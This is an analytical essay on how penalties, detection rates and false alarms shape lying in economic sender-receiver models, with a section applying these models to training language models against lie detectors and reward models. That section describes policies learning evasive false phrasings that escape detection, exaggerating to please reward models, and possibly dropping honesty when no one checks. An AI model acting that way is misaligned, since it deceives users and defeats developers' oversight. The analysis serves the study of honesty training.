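The penalty can now take any form, not just a squared fine. Suppose all sellers are honest and the buyer believes every claim. A seller who then overstates by δ reduces their loss on the order from b² to (b − δ)², a gain of 2bδ − δ². Honesty is an equilibrium exactly when, for every size of lie, the expected penalty is at least this gain. With b = 0.25, the gain is 0.0225 for a lie of 0.05 and 0.04 for a lie of 0.1. It peaks at 0.0625 for a lie of 0.25 and returns to zero at 0.5, where the order exceeds the seller's ideal by as much as it would fall short after an honest claim.

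A squared penalty fails this test for small δ, however large k is. A flat expected penalty, the same for every lie, passes if it is at least b², or 0.0625. A proportional penalty of c per unit of exaggeration passes if c is at least 2b, or 0.5, because the gain per unit, 2b − δ, is largest for the smallest lies. If a flat penalty is added to a squared one with k = 1, the flat part needs to be only about 0.031.

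| Expected penalty for a lie of size δ | When honesty is an equilibrium (b = 0.25) | Lie told to a trusting buyer if the penalty is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, kδ² | never | b/(1 + k) |
| Proportional, cδ | c is at least 0.5 | b − c/2 |
| Flat, P | P is at least 0.0625 | b, the same as with no penalty |

(The last column leaves out sellers so near the top of the scale that they have no room for the full lie.)

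These thresholds come from the running example, but published models contain similar ones. *Who Says What* (2026) studies people in a network who each want their action to match their neighbours' actions, and some of the neighbours take reports at face value. The lying cost is γ per unit of misreporting. Reporting truthfully to such a neighbour is best when γ is at least 2σw times the gap between the sender's action and the action the sender expects from the neighbour after an honest report. Here σ is the weight on matching, and w is how far the neighbour's action moves for each unit of the claim. Setting σ and w to 1 and the gap to b gives a threshold of 2b. The penalty has to be steeper when the listener responds more strongly, so a penalty that keeps a sender honest with one listener can fail with another.

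*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) is the closest match for flat costs. Its sender always wants the receiver to take the high action, which is worth 1 to the sender, and incurs a fixed cost whenever the message differs from the truth. Pei calls senders "ethical" if that cost exceeds 1, and all other senders would mislead a receiver who believed them.

Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, study a monopolist who designs a menu of quantities and prices for customers with private valuations. Any customer who misstates their valuation incurs a fixed cost. A customer never benefits from posing as someone with almost the same valuation, because the gain is smaller than the cost. Customers are therefore tempted, if at all, only by offers meant for someone whose valuation is sufficiently different from their own. As the fixed cost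 falls, that difference shrinks towards zero. Severinov and Tam suspect that real lying costs combine a fixed part with a part that grows with the lie. If so, Kartik's result that almost everyone exaggerates depends on the fixed part being small compared with the gain from lying.

A penalty that passes the test makes honesty an equilibrium, but not the only one. With a flat penalty of exactly 0.0625, there is another equilibrium in which sellers below 0.5 tell the truth and all the others claim 1, because the buyer takes any claim from 0.5 to just under 1 as a sign of worthless goods. To rule out lying however the buyer interprets claims, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5, 24 times as much. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) applies a similarly strict standard, under which the worst result of honesty must be at least as good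 as the best result of lying. Participants then don't need to work out what anyone else will do. If the designer can check everybody, some combination of detection probabilities and fines always meets this standard.

### What a weak penalty does

Suppose the flat expected penalty is 0.04, about two thirds of what honesty requires, and the buyer is credulous. A lie smaller than 0.1 gains the seller less than the penalty takes away. But because the penalty is the same for any lie, a seller who lies at all claims the full t + 0.25, or 1 if that would exceed the scale. Everyone with goods worth less than 0.9 does this. Raising the penalty to 0.06 still leaves every seller below 0.8 lying just as much as before, and at 0.0625 they all stop. A developer who increased such a penalty gradually would see little change in the size of the lies and might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

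A seller who always wants a larger order exaggerates more. With b = 1 and a flat penalty of 0.25, every seller whose goods are worth less than 0.866 claims they are perfect, and the rest report honestly.

Matters get worse under a flat penalty when the buyer is alert and discounts the seller's claims. Under the squared cost, the buyer's discount and the seller's exaggeration push each other up until both settle at b/k. Under a flat penalty, a seller who faces a discount of 0.25 can add 0.5 to the claim for the same penalty, so claims keep rising until they reach the top of the scale. With a penalty of 0.04, there is an equilibrium in which sellers whose goods are worth less than 0.1 tell the truth and everyone else claims 1, if the buyer takes any unexpected claim as a sign that the goods are worthless. The buyer's average loss is then 0.061, not much better than the 0.083 under babbling.

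Proportional penalties that are too small to make sellers honest do less damage. At c = 0.4, sellers with quality up to 0.694 claim 1.25 times their true quality, so the buyer can divide by 1.25 to recover it. Sellers above 0.694 all claim 1, so the buyer can't tell them apart. Below that cutoff, exaggeration grows with quality instead of levelling off as in Kartik's model.

Even a slight aversion to lying can disrupt communication that would otherwise be informative. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) considers senders who care almost entirely about the receiver's action, whatever the facts, and prefer honesty only to break ties. With two possible states of the world, this preference helps stabilise informative equilibria. With more than two, it can do so only when the sender lies in just one state or only one message is ever a lie.

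### Detection that depends on the claim

So far only the product pF has mattered. But the two factors have different origins, and the chance of detection is usually harder to control than the penalty.

Large lies are often easier to catch. Suppose the detection probability p is 2δ, so that a lie of 0.05 has a 10 percent chance of being caught and a lie of 0.25 has a 50 percent chance. With a fixed fine F, the expected penalty is 2Fδ, which is proportional to the lie, and honesty is possible once F reaches 0.25. If the authority also makes the fine proportional to the lie, the expected penalty grows with δ², and exaggeration returns however steep the fine. Leniency towards small lies does the most harm when the detector already tends to miss them. Exaggeration also returns under a fixed fine if the detection probability grows with the square of the lie.

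Some instruments cannot prove small lies. Ferraioli and Ventre give the example of a GPS logger that checks where people claim to be. If its reading may be off by some distance, it exposes only claims farther than that from the reading. In the running example, suppose that lies of up to 0.05 always escape and that every larger one carries an expected penalty of at least 0.0625. Sellers then add 0.05, except those above 0.95, who all claim 1. An alert buyer subtracts the 0.05 and orders the right amount from everyone outside that top group. As in Kartik's model, the exaggeration is bounded and an alert listener can discount it. But only a better instrument can reduce it, because a higher fine has no effect on lies within the tolerance.

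Ferraioli and Ventre distinguish a faulty device from a perfect one that the designer uses on only some people. The faulty device's chance of catching a lie can depend on the truth. With the perfect device, the designer knows only the report when choosing whom to check, so p depends on the report alone. For example, an auditor might check high claims more often than low ones.

Tam's *Essays in the economics of costly misrepresentation* models a receiver who chooses which claims to inspect and pays for each inspection. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the best news make precise, true claims. Senders with the worst news falsely make the same claims, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a true but vague claim, which the receiver never inspects. Inspection therefore keeps the middle group honest but makes their claims less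 precise.

Detection may also depend on how many others lie, so widespread honesty and widespread lying can each persist under the same fine. Suppose an inspector gets a tip about every liar among 100 sellers but can follow up only ten, and the fine is 0.2. If up to ten sellers lie, the inspector catches them all, and the expected penalty of 0.2 is more than enough to deter lying. If 80 lie, each has a one-in-eight chance of being caught, and the expected penalty of 0.025 deters no one.

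When nobody can check a claim, p is zero and the claim is cheap talk, however large the fine. Real reports often mix cheap talk with claims that are costly to distort. In Kartik's example, a firm incurs costs to manipulate its reported earnings, but its accompanying explanations are free. Ferraioli and Ventre show that full honesty is demanding when some people can't be checked. For a group deciding on a public project from its members' reported valuations, they prove that any mechanism meeting their standard must, in some cases, check an expected number of people proportional to the group's size.

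### False alarms

If a detector flags true claims at a false positive rate φ, honest sellers sometimes pay the fine too. A liar expects to pay pF and an honest seller φF, so only the difference, (p − φ)F, deters lying. Under a fixed fine, honesty is an equilibrium if this difference is at least b².

Cundy and Gleave's detector illustrates the trade-off. At its strict setting, where it catches only about 35 percent of falsehoods, a fine of 0.18 would be enough in the running example. At its loose setting, a fine of 0.084 would be enough, but the detector would flag honest sellers a quarter of the time. They would therefore pay an average of 0.021 each, about a third of the most a seller could gain by lying.

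Honest sellers may respond by saying nothing, which never benefits them in Kartik's model. Under the loose setting, a seller who makes an honest claim pays a quarter of the fine on average, while a silent seller pays nothing if the detector never flags silence. With a fine of 0.084, the 8 percent of sellers with the worst goods stay silent, and the buyer correctly treats silence as a sign of poor quality. If a cautious authority raises the fine to 1, 62 percent stay silent. None of these sellers lies, but the buyer can no longer tell them apart. Under the strict setting, which produces hardly any false alarms, a fine of 1 would silence almost no one.

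### Deterrence and avoidance

The idea that p and F act through their product comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Detection takes police and court time, while a fine only transfers money, so a government can keep the expected penalty constant at less expense by catching fewer offenders and fining each more. In the running example, an expected penalty of 0.0625 can come from a 50 percent chance of paying 0.125 or a 1 percent chance of paying 6.25. The two are equivalent only for someone indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk fear the rare, large fine more, and people who enjoy risk fear it less.

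Allingham and Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), which Kartik cites as an example of random auditing, applies this reasoning to tax returns. A taxpayer who hides a dollar of income saves the tax on it but pays a higher rate on that dollar if an audit uncovers it. With a tax rate of 30 percent and a penalty rate of 60 percent, a taxpayer does better by hiding some income unless the chance of an audit is at least one half. Because the penalty is proportional to the income hidden, full honesty is attainable, just as it is in the running example once c reaches 2b. Risk aversion affects how much an evader hides but not the one-half threshold, because hiding the first dollar risks very little.

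Ferraioli and Ventre reach a version of Becker's conclusion for their stricter standard. With high enough fines, the designer needs to check only a constant number of people on average, however many take part. They concede that fines that large may be impossible to enforce. Limits on fines can also change what senders report. Bertomeu cites a 2026 analysis by Caskey in which bounded penalties can lead senders with low values to pool, the reverse of Kartik's pattern.

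Becker's argument assumes that the authority sets the chance of detection. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), Arun Malik let offenders spend resources to lower that chance, as a speeding driver does by buying a radar detector. A higher fine then deters some people but leads those who still offend to spend more on avoiding capture. That spending benefits no one else, so the highest possible fine may no longer be the best one.

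In the running example, suppose a seller can disguise a lie completely for 0.03. No fine can then make sellers honest, because a lie costs at most 0.03 and the best lie gains 0.0625. If disguise only lowers the chance of detection, a fine can still work, but it may have to be much larger. Suppose the chance of detection starts at one half, and each 0.01 a seller spends on disguise cuts the remaining chance by 63 percent. Without disguise, a fine of 0.125 would be enough. With disguise, the fine must be about 3.8, roughly 30 times as high. A seller who lied despite that fine would spend 0.0525 on disguise and face a detection chance of about a quarter of 1 percent. Making disguise harder would promote honesty more than raising the fine further.

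### Where the comparison with training strains

When the policy is in the seller's role, the bias comes from a reward model that scores some overstated answers above true ones. A developer can then apply the honesty conditions by comparing the expected penalty for the smallest falsehoods with the extra reward they earn. But the conditions describe a sender who knows the payoffs and chooses the best reply.

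A policy need not reason about payoffs. It learns from its own samples, so a profitable lie that never appears in them has no effect, and neither does a penalty that is never applied. Becker's idea of making up for rarer detection with a harsher penalty therefore works poorly in training. Suppose the detector catches one lie in a thousand, and the penalty is set at 62.5 to keep the expected penalty pF at 0.0625. In a batch of 64 lies, there is a 94 percent chance that the detector flags none, in which case lying brings only gains in that batch.

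With a simple learning rule, the rare large penalty could still balance this out over many batches. GRPO, however, usually divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains eight false answers that would otherwise score the same, and the detector flags one, that answer ends up roughly two and a half standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The other seven are just as false, but training makes them more likely because they score above the average, so beyond a certain point, raising F cannot make up for a low p.

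Avoidance also works differently, since it requires no plan. If some false phrasings happen to escape the detector, they keep their full reward and become more common. A policy's loss from disguise is the reward it gives up by using the odd phrasing, plus the KL penalty. A strong KL penalty can thus discourage evasion, much as a high price discourages drivers from buying radar detectors, provided that evasive phrasings are rare in the reference model. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could lead to either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions.

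Developers often train the policy against a fixed reward model, which never learns to discount inflated answers and so behaves like the credulous buyer. With a squared cost and k = 1, the policy would then exaggerate by 0.125, half the 0.25 by which a seller exaggerates to an alert buyer. A user who had read Kartik and subtracted 0.25 would therefore correct too much. If developers retrain the reward model on the policy's newer answers, it may begin to discount them, which would push the policy to exaggerate more. A reward model may also have no equivalent of the seller's ideal order and score every larger claim higher. The policy then resembles the seller with b = 1, and if a flat penalty is too weak, it makes the largest claims available.

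Kartik's buyer knows how much lying costs the seller, but users seldom know what penalties a policy faced. In Pei's model, receivers arrive one at a time and see the record of past claims and facts, but don't know the sender's lying cost. Suppose the state favours the high action 30 percent of the time. A patient sender with no aversion to lying can then earn nearly 0.6 per period, twice what it would earn by being honest, if receivers think its lying cost might be almost as large as its gain from lying. If it were common knowledge that the sender had no aversion to lying, it could earn at most 0.3.

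The penalty also ends when training does. A seller who learned that audits had stopped would return to cheap talk at once, but a deployed policy whose weights no longer change keeps the habits it learned in training. A successful penalty therefore ends up resembling a dislike of lying more than a fine. We cannot tell from pF whether those habits extend to questions unlike those in training, or whether they persist when the policy can detect that nobody is checking.

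Finally, if a checker only compares answers with the facts, the penalty falls on honest mistakes as well as lies. Whether a false answer is a lie in Sobel's sense depends on what the policy "knows", which such a checker cannot observe. A policy that is right 80 percent of the time on some kind of question faces the equivalent of a 20 percent false alarm rate whenever it gives its best answer. A large penalty can therefore lead it to answer vaguely or not at all, as it did with the honest sellers. A detector that reads internal activations comes closer to testing for lies, but it also raises false alarms.

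The checker's reference answers may be wrong. Bertomeu's model of private reference points fits this case fairly well, because in that model stronger enforcement can make reports convey errors in the reference point instead of information about the facts. Similarly, a policy that has learned to predict the mistakes in an answer key would receive more reward for repeating them than for correcting them.

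## What changes when the listener also learns that a lie was caught?

In nearly all the schemes so far, an authority received the detector's verdict and collected a fine, while the buyer heard only the claim. Suppose now that the buyer receives the verdict and nobody pays a fine. When the seller's claim is false, the buyer learns with probability p that it is false, but does not learn the true quality. True claims are never flagged as false. The seller still has a reason to fear detection, because a buyer who catches a lie will order a different amount. This reaction can make sellers honest or lead them to lie more than before, depending on how far the two sides' interests agree and whether the seller can commit to a way of reporting.

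### When interests partly agree

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and Consequences*, adds such a detector to Crawford and Sobel's game. With squared losses and an imperfect detector, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer learns every seller's exact quality if b is at most 1/4 and

½ − ½√(1 − 16b²) ≤ p ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²).

With b = 0.1, p can be from 0.042 to 0.984, so a detector that catches one lie in 24 may be enough. With b = 0.2, the range is 0.2 to 0.873, and with b = 0.25, only p = 0.5 works. For any larger bias, no imperfect detector is enough.

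In Balbuzanov's construction, the buyer's response to a caught lie keeps the seller honest. The buyer orders nothing after catching a false claim of 0.5 or more, and orders the maximum, 1, after catching a false claim below 0.5. Suppose the seller's goods have quality 0.2, the seller wants an order b = 0.2 above that, or 0.4, and the buyer catches a lie with probability p = 0.2. Honesty brings an order of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04. If the seller claims 0.4, the buyer orders 0.4 four times in five and 1 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.072. A claim of 0.5 brings an order of 0.5 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 0.04, the same as honesty. Every other lie is worse, so this seller gains nothing by lying.

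A milder response would not deter the lie. If the buyer assumed the average, 0.5, after catching a lie, this seller could claim 0.4 and lose only 0.002. Balbuzanov observes that economists sometimes justify lying costs by the damage a liar suffers on discovery, and that this model derives such a cost instead of assuming it. The size of that cost depends on how the buyer reacts.

Buyers might not react this way. Since nobody lies in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what the buyer should conclude from a lie, and the theory permits either extreme. Balbuzanov gives the example of a lawyer who calls a witness caught feigning ignorance but drops one caught feigning knowledge. That is reasonable when people lie in both directions. But a buyer who knows that sellers want larger orders, and who catches a false claim of 0.4, would more naturally suspect that the goods are worth less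 than 0.4 than that they are perfect.

A detector can be so good that a seller may gain by lying in order to be caught. With b = 0.1 and p = 0.99, a seller with goods worth 0.9 could claim 0.19. The buyer would catch the lie 99 times in 100 and then order 1, the seller's ideal. The seller's average loss would be 0.0066, compared with 0.01 from honesty. The buyer cannot solve this by ordering nothing after catching that claim, because sellers with worthless goods would then start making it, since being caught would leave them no worse off than honesty.

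Vague claims remove the difficulty. Suppose each seller says "my quality is at least t" and the buyer assumes the lowest value, as with Grossman's apples. "At least 0.19" is true of goods worth 0.9, so their seller can no longer use it as a lie. Full revelation is then possible at every detection rate above the lower limit, but it isn't guaranteed. The interval reports of cheap talk also remain an equilibrium at any rate below 1, if buyers and sellers treat the words as a code and ignore their literal meaning.

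### When the seller always wants a larger order

If the seller wants the largest possible order whatever the quality, full honesty is impossible. A seller with worthless goods gets nothing by telling the truth, so no response to a caught lie can leave that seller worse off. *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (Dziuda and Salas, 2018) studies this case and singles out one equilibrium by restricting how the buyer interprets unexpected behaviour. As *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes it, that equilibrium has two quality cutoffs. Sellers below the lower cutoff claim a quality above the upper one, and everybody else tells the truth.

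If all qualities are equally likely and the seller's payoff is the size of the order, the lower cutoff is 2(1 − p)/(4 − 3p) and the upper cutoff is 1 minus that. With p = 0.5, they are 0.4 and 0.6. A buyer who catches a lie knows only that the quality is below 0.4, and orders 0.2. After any unflagged claim above 0.6, the buyer orders 0.6, because liars choose higher claims more often, to the degree that makes expected quality the same after each of these claims. A liar receives an order of 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, or 0.4 on average, so sellers with goods worth more than 0.4 do better by telling the truth.

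Sellers with mid-quality goods stay honest because a buyer who caught them lying would assume their goods were the worst. The buyer therefore takes their claims at face value. Honest sellers with the best goods fare worse, since even perfect goods bring an order of only 0.6.

Better detection reduces lying here. The share of sellers who lie is close to one half when p is near zero, and falls to 40 percent at p = 0.5 and 25 percent at p = 0.8. The buyer's average loss falls too, from 0.083 to 0.059 and then 0.026.

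### When the seller commits to a rule

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, keep the conflict of interest but let the seller commit to a reporting rule before learning the quality. The rule sets how often the seller makes each claim at each quality level, and the buyer knows it. A firm is in roughly this position when it publishes a grading scheme and binds its inspectors to it.

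Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3 and otherwise bad. The buyer purchases if the probability that it is good is at least one half, and the seller wants a sale either way. Without a detector, the seller's best rule is to call every good product "good" and 43 percent of bad products "good" too. True and false claims of "good" then each make up 30 percent of all reports, so a product called "good" has a one-half probability of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to purchase. The seller makes a sale 60 percent of the time, and the buyer decides correctly 70 percent of the time, which is no better than never buying.

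Now let the buyer catch a lie with probability q (Min and Ederer's symbol for the detection rate). If the seller's rule stayed the same, a detector with q = 0.5 would raise the buyer's correct decisions to 85 percent. But an unflagged "good" would then be more convincing than it needs to be, and the seller can use up the surplus by lying more. The buyer remains willing to purchase as long as uncaught lies make up no more than 43 percent of the reports on bad products. The seller therefore lies about a bad product with probability

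0.43/(1 − q).

This reaches 1 when q is about 0.57, and up to that point the detector doesn't change sales or the buyer's decisions. Min and Ederer's general formula for the threshold is 1 − μ(1 − t)/(t(1 − μ)), where μ is the prior chance of a good product and t is here the lowest chance of a good product at which the buyer will purchase. With μ = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.571. The table follows from their formulas.

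| Detection rate q | Bad products called good (percent) | Good products called bad (percent) | Sales (percent) | Buyer's correct decisions (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.30 | 61 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 86 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.57 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 95 | 56 | 47 | 83 |
| 0.90 | 97 | 77 | 39 | 91 |

Above the threshold, the seller also calls good products bad. At q = 0.8, the buyer catches four in five of these lies, and each caught lie reveals a good product and leads to a sale. The remaining fifth mix with true reports of "bad", so that a product with an unflagged "bad" report has a one-half chance of being good, and the buyer purchases it too. The seller loses a sale only when the buyer catches a false "good". Still, the buyer gains from every further improvement in the detector.

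Even this gain depends on the product having only two possible qualities. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more qualities, if the buyer still only chooses whether to purchase, detection changes neither side's payoff, even if it catches every lie. Catching a lie rules out the quality the seller named but doesn't reveal which of the others is true. For instance, if sellers of the best and the worst goods both say "middling", a buyer who learns that this is a lie still can't tell whether the product is the best or the worst.

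Even when a product can only be good or bad, the seller can avoid detection by being vague. The seller can say "it is either good or bad" about every good product and 43 percent of bad ones, and "bad" about the rest. None of these statements is false, so the detector never catches a lie, and the seller still makes a sale 60 percent of the time.

False alarms do hurt the seller. If the detector also flags a small enough share r of true claims, sales fall from 60 percent to 60(1 − r) percent, but the buyer's payoff does not improve. Revealing the quality at random, whatever the seller says, would help the buyer more. Doing so half the time would raise correct decisions to 85 percent. The seller's message would matter only when the buyer does not learn the quality, and the seller could not offset the disclosure by lying more.

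### Why the predictions differ

Balbuzanov's result differs from Dziuda and Salas's because it assumes that the seller's interests are closer to the buyer's. A seller with a small bias does not want an order far above the goods' true quality, so the buyer can punish a lie with an order that is either too large or too small. This means that even sellers with worthless goods can be punished. When the seller always wants a larger order, the buyer can punish only with a small one, which does not hurt the sellers with the worst goods.

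In both Dziuda and Salas's model and Min and Ederer's, the seller wants as much as he can get, but only Min and Ederer's seller can commit to a rule for when to lie. In Dziuda and Salas's model, the seller looks at the goods before deciding whether to lie, and better detection means that lying pays for fewer sellers. In Min and Ederer's, the seller chooses the whole rule in advance, so he can set the amount of lying at the most the buyer will tolerate, and better detection raises that amount.

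Min and Ederer also consider partial commitment, which binds the seller only with probability α. Otherwise, the seller sees the product and then says whatever benefits them most. In the example above with α = 1/3, the buyer's correct decisions rise from 70 to about 81 percent as q approaches 0.36, then drop back to 70 percent and stay there until q reaches 0.57. A better detector can therefore hurt the buyer. The early gain arises because commitment is too weak for an unflagged claim to convince the buyer, so sellers of good products call them bad and hope that the buyer catches the lie. Few real sellers would try this, so the gain deserves less weight than the flat stretch that follows it.

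The evidence from politics does not clearly favour either account. Min and Ederer cite an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which fact-checks barely changed how people rated candidates or meant to vote, as expected if liars adjust to detection. Sadakane and Tam cite studies by Nyhan and Reifler and by Lim in which fact-checking made politicians less likely to say false things, which better fits sellers without commitment. This finding also fits politicians who simply dislike exposure, a motive that Min and Ederer leave out and say would work against their result.

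### When the buyer pays to check

In the models so far, detection has been automatic. Sadakane and Tam develop the model in Tam's essays, in which the buyer pays for each inspection and learns only whether the claim is true. As in Dziuda and Salas's game, the seller always wants a larger order. In the buyer's best equilibrium, the worst sellers make the same claims as the best, and those in the middle make vague claims.

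Sadakane and Tam illustrate the incentives with a simpler equilibrium, in which an inspection costs 25/288, or about 0.087. Sellers with goods worth 0.5 or more say "at least 0.5", and sellers with goods worth less than 0.25 falsely say the same. The rest say "between 0.25 and 0.5", and the buyer orders 0.375. On hearing "at least 0.5", the buyer orders 0.542 without an inspection, 0.75 after confirming the claim and 0.125 after exposing a lie. If the seller's payoff is the size of the order, the buyer inspects 40 percent of these claims. A seller who lies then gets an average order of 0.375, the same as for saying "between 0.25 and 0.5", so sellers in that range have no reason to exaggerate.

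What the buyer learns from each of these inspections is worth only what the inspection costs, so the buyer is indifferent about inspecting. The same holds in the buyer's best equilibrium, so all of the buyer's gain comes from deterring middling sellers from claiming to be at the top. Some sellers must still lie, or the buyer would have no reason to inspect, but liars never make up more than a tenth of all sellers.

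At the same price, this buyer would do worse with an inspection that revealed the exact quality. At a cost of 0.087, that inspection would not be worth buying, because it removes an average loss of only 0.083. Lie detection at that cost can reduce the buyer's loss, including the cost of inspections, to 0.053. At a cost of 0.01, the loss is 0.0100 with inspections that reveal the quality and 0.0087 with lie detection. Lie detection deters exaggeration because the buyer takes a middling seller caught lying for a bad one. If the inspection also reveals the quality, the seller still gets the order that the goods deserve, so exaggerating carries no risk. In Min and Ederer's model, the seller commits to a reporting rule and adjusts all of it to the detector. This removes the deterrent, so revealing the quality serves the buyer better there.

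Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, assumes that the seller does not know the buyer's checking cost. The worst sellers keep lying even as that cost approaches zero, because if nobody lied, the buyer would have no reason to pay even a trivial cost to check, and lying would become safe.

Shaver also casts some doubt on the safe, vague claim in the middle. In Sadakane and Tam's equilibrium, a middling seller does not state the exact quality because the buyer may assume the worst about any claim that sellers do not normally make. Shaver's buyer takes such claims at face value, so the better of the middling sellers would state their true quality, and middling sellers would no longer all make the same vague claim. Apart from one borderline case, the buyer in Shaver's model checks each claim that sellers actually use some of the time.

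### Flagging answers to users

A penalty on falsehoods changes what training favours, whatever users believe. A warning shown to users beside a false answer changes the policy only if their reactions, such as purchases or ratings, feed back into training. Without that feedback, users gain information but the policy stays the same. In the two-quality example without feedback, a detector that catches half of all lies raises the share of correct decisions from 70 to 85 percent.

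The effect of feedback depends largely on how the developer uses it. Suppose a company releases several versions of a sales assistant, waits for users to learn how far to trust each, and keeps the one that sells the most. The company is choosing a whole reporting rule by its long-run results, which is close to commitment, so Min and Ederer's result becomes a serious concern. As q rises from zero to 0.5, the share of answers that carry a warning rises from zero to 30 percent, but users decide no better than before. The system would look useful if the company counted warnings, so it would have to measure users' decisions instead. Training against users whose level of trust stays fixed involves no such commitment, because the policy learns only what earns reward at that level of trust.

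Balbuzanov's model suggests that how well a warning deters false answers depends on what users do after seeing it. If they fall back on what they would have assumed anyway, the assistant loses little by giving a false answer. The warning deters more if it leads them to drop the recommendation altogether. In Dziuda and Salas's equilibrium, users have a reason to discount the most favourable answers, whether true or false, even when no warning appears.

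Links that let users check a claim are a weaker safeguard than automatic warnings because, as in Shaver's model, people stop opening them once they expect the answers to be true. Neither method catches an answer that is too vague to be false. Penalizing falsehoods in training misses these answers too, but a developer can also give vague answers a lower reward.

If a developer has already trained the policy against the same detector that warns users, the falsehoods that remain will tend to be those the detector misses. It will then flag a smaller share of the false answers that users see, and users will learn less from the absence of a warning.

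## Do people and language models exaggerate as the models predict?

The models discussed so far assume that senders work out which claim benefits them most and that receivers take this into account. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratories, mostly with cheap-talk games, for which the theory sets an upper limit on how much a receiver can learn. Senders who reveal more than this limit may dislike lying, or they may think fewer steps ahead than the theory assumes.

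### People and free talk

Cai and Wang (2006) had senders report one of five possible values using five matching messages. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, they found that messages carried less information as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication. Average payoffs were still very close to those in equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, both with five values and with three.

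A later experiment helps explain how people can reveal so much and gain so little from it. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), 74 people, most of them undergraduates, played 30 rounds of a game much like the running example. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100. The receiver saw only the sender's message and chose a number on the same scale, losing one point for each unit between that number and the target. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 80 above the target in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the rest, which correspond to biases of b = 0.4 and b = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In half the sessions senders picked a number as their message, and in the other half they typed whatever they liked.

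At the larger bias, babbling is the only equilibrium, so the receiver should always choose 0, which misses the target by 50 on average. At the smaller bias, the sender can also reveal whether the target is below −80, and the average miss falls to 41. The table compares these figures with the averages implied by Minozzi and Woon's regressions.

| Bias | Average miss in the most informative equilibrium | Average miss with numeric messages | Average miss with typed messages |
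|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (b = 0.4) | 50 | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| 40 (b = 0.2) | 41 | 37.2 | 29.8 |

Receivers who got numeric messages at the larger bias did not ignore them. Their choices were about 29 points away from 0 on average, but they missed the target by as much as if they had never read a message. Over all 30 rounds, the equilibria in the table would produce a correlation of about 0.37 between the target and the receiver's choice. The actual correlation was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with typed messages. (Everyone played the larger bias first, so practice may account for some of the improvement at the smaller one.)

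Typed messages conveyed more information than numbers did. Minozzi and Woon had expected typed messages to bring people closer to equilibrium, because it is easier to be vague in words than with a number. The result makes it unlikely that people overcommunicate merely because experimenters ask them for exact figures.

Minozzi and Woon, summarizing earlier experiments, write that senders simply add an amount to the truth, but not in a stable way. Kartik's model predicts roughly this kind of exaggeration, but in the model it is harmless because it is regular. When one sender adds 20 and another adds 70, a receiver can't correct both reports by subtracting the same amount.

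Adding the bias to the true value is a sender's best strategy only if the receiver believes every claim. Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, point out that once receivers start to discount claims, senders who face no penalty for exaggerating inflate them until they all reach the end of the scale and communication breaks down.

Their experiment suggests that many senders don't reason this far. Its 92 participants played a version in which the sender could say only "High" or "Low". In equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 30 says "High" for any target above −60. Given how receivers actually responded, the best cutoff was about −33, and senders who saw one target at a time came close to it. Other senders had to choose a cutoff before seeing the target, which Minozzi and Woon expected to make them plan more carefully. These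 senders seem to have followed a rule of thumb instead, since their cutoffs averaged near 0, the literal boundary between low and high numbers.

Such habits can weaken with experience. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences reported to one receiver at the same time. Exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. According to Minozzi and Woon, models of limited reasoning or gradual learning only partly explain this. Any dislike of lying the senders felt was too weak to keep their claims informative.

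### Lies that nobody can catch

A sender in these games may stay close to the truth out of honesty or because of a guess about the receiver. Researchers isolate honesty with a task that has no receiver to persuade. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but if everyone is honest, each number should make up about a sixth of the reports.

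*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average if everyone is honest and 1 is the average if everyone claims the highest payoff, the average report was 0.234. For a six-sided die, that is an average of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 for honest reports and 6 for maximal lying. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even though they faced no fine and no chance of exposure.

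Higher stakes made almost no difference, even though the most a participant could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. An extra dollar at stake changed the average by 0.005 or less. A lying cost with a fixed money value doesn't easily explain this. In Kartik's model, a seller who gains more from each step of exaggeration exaggerates more, so to fit this result, these participants' cost of lying would have to rise with the stakes.

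Some people also lied by less than they could have. In almost every study with six outcomes, people reported the second-best outcome more than a sixth of the time, so some of them must have turned a low roll into a five when a six would have paid more. A cost that rises with the size of the lie would explain this. But people may also care about how their report looks, and a five looks less suspicious than a six.

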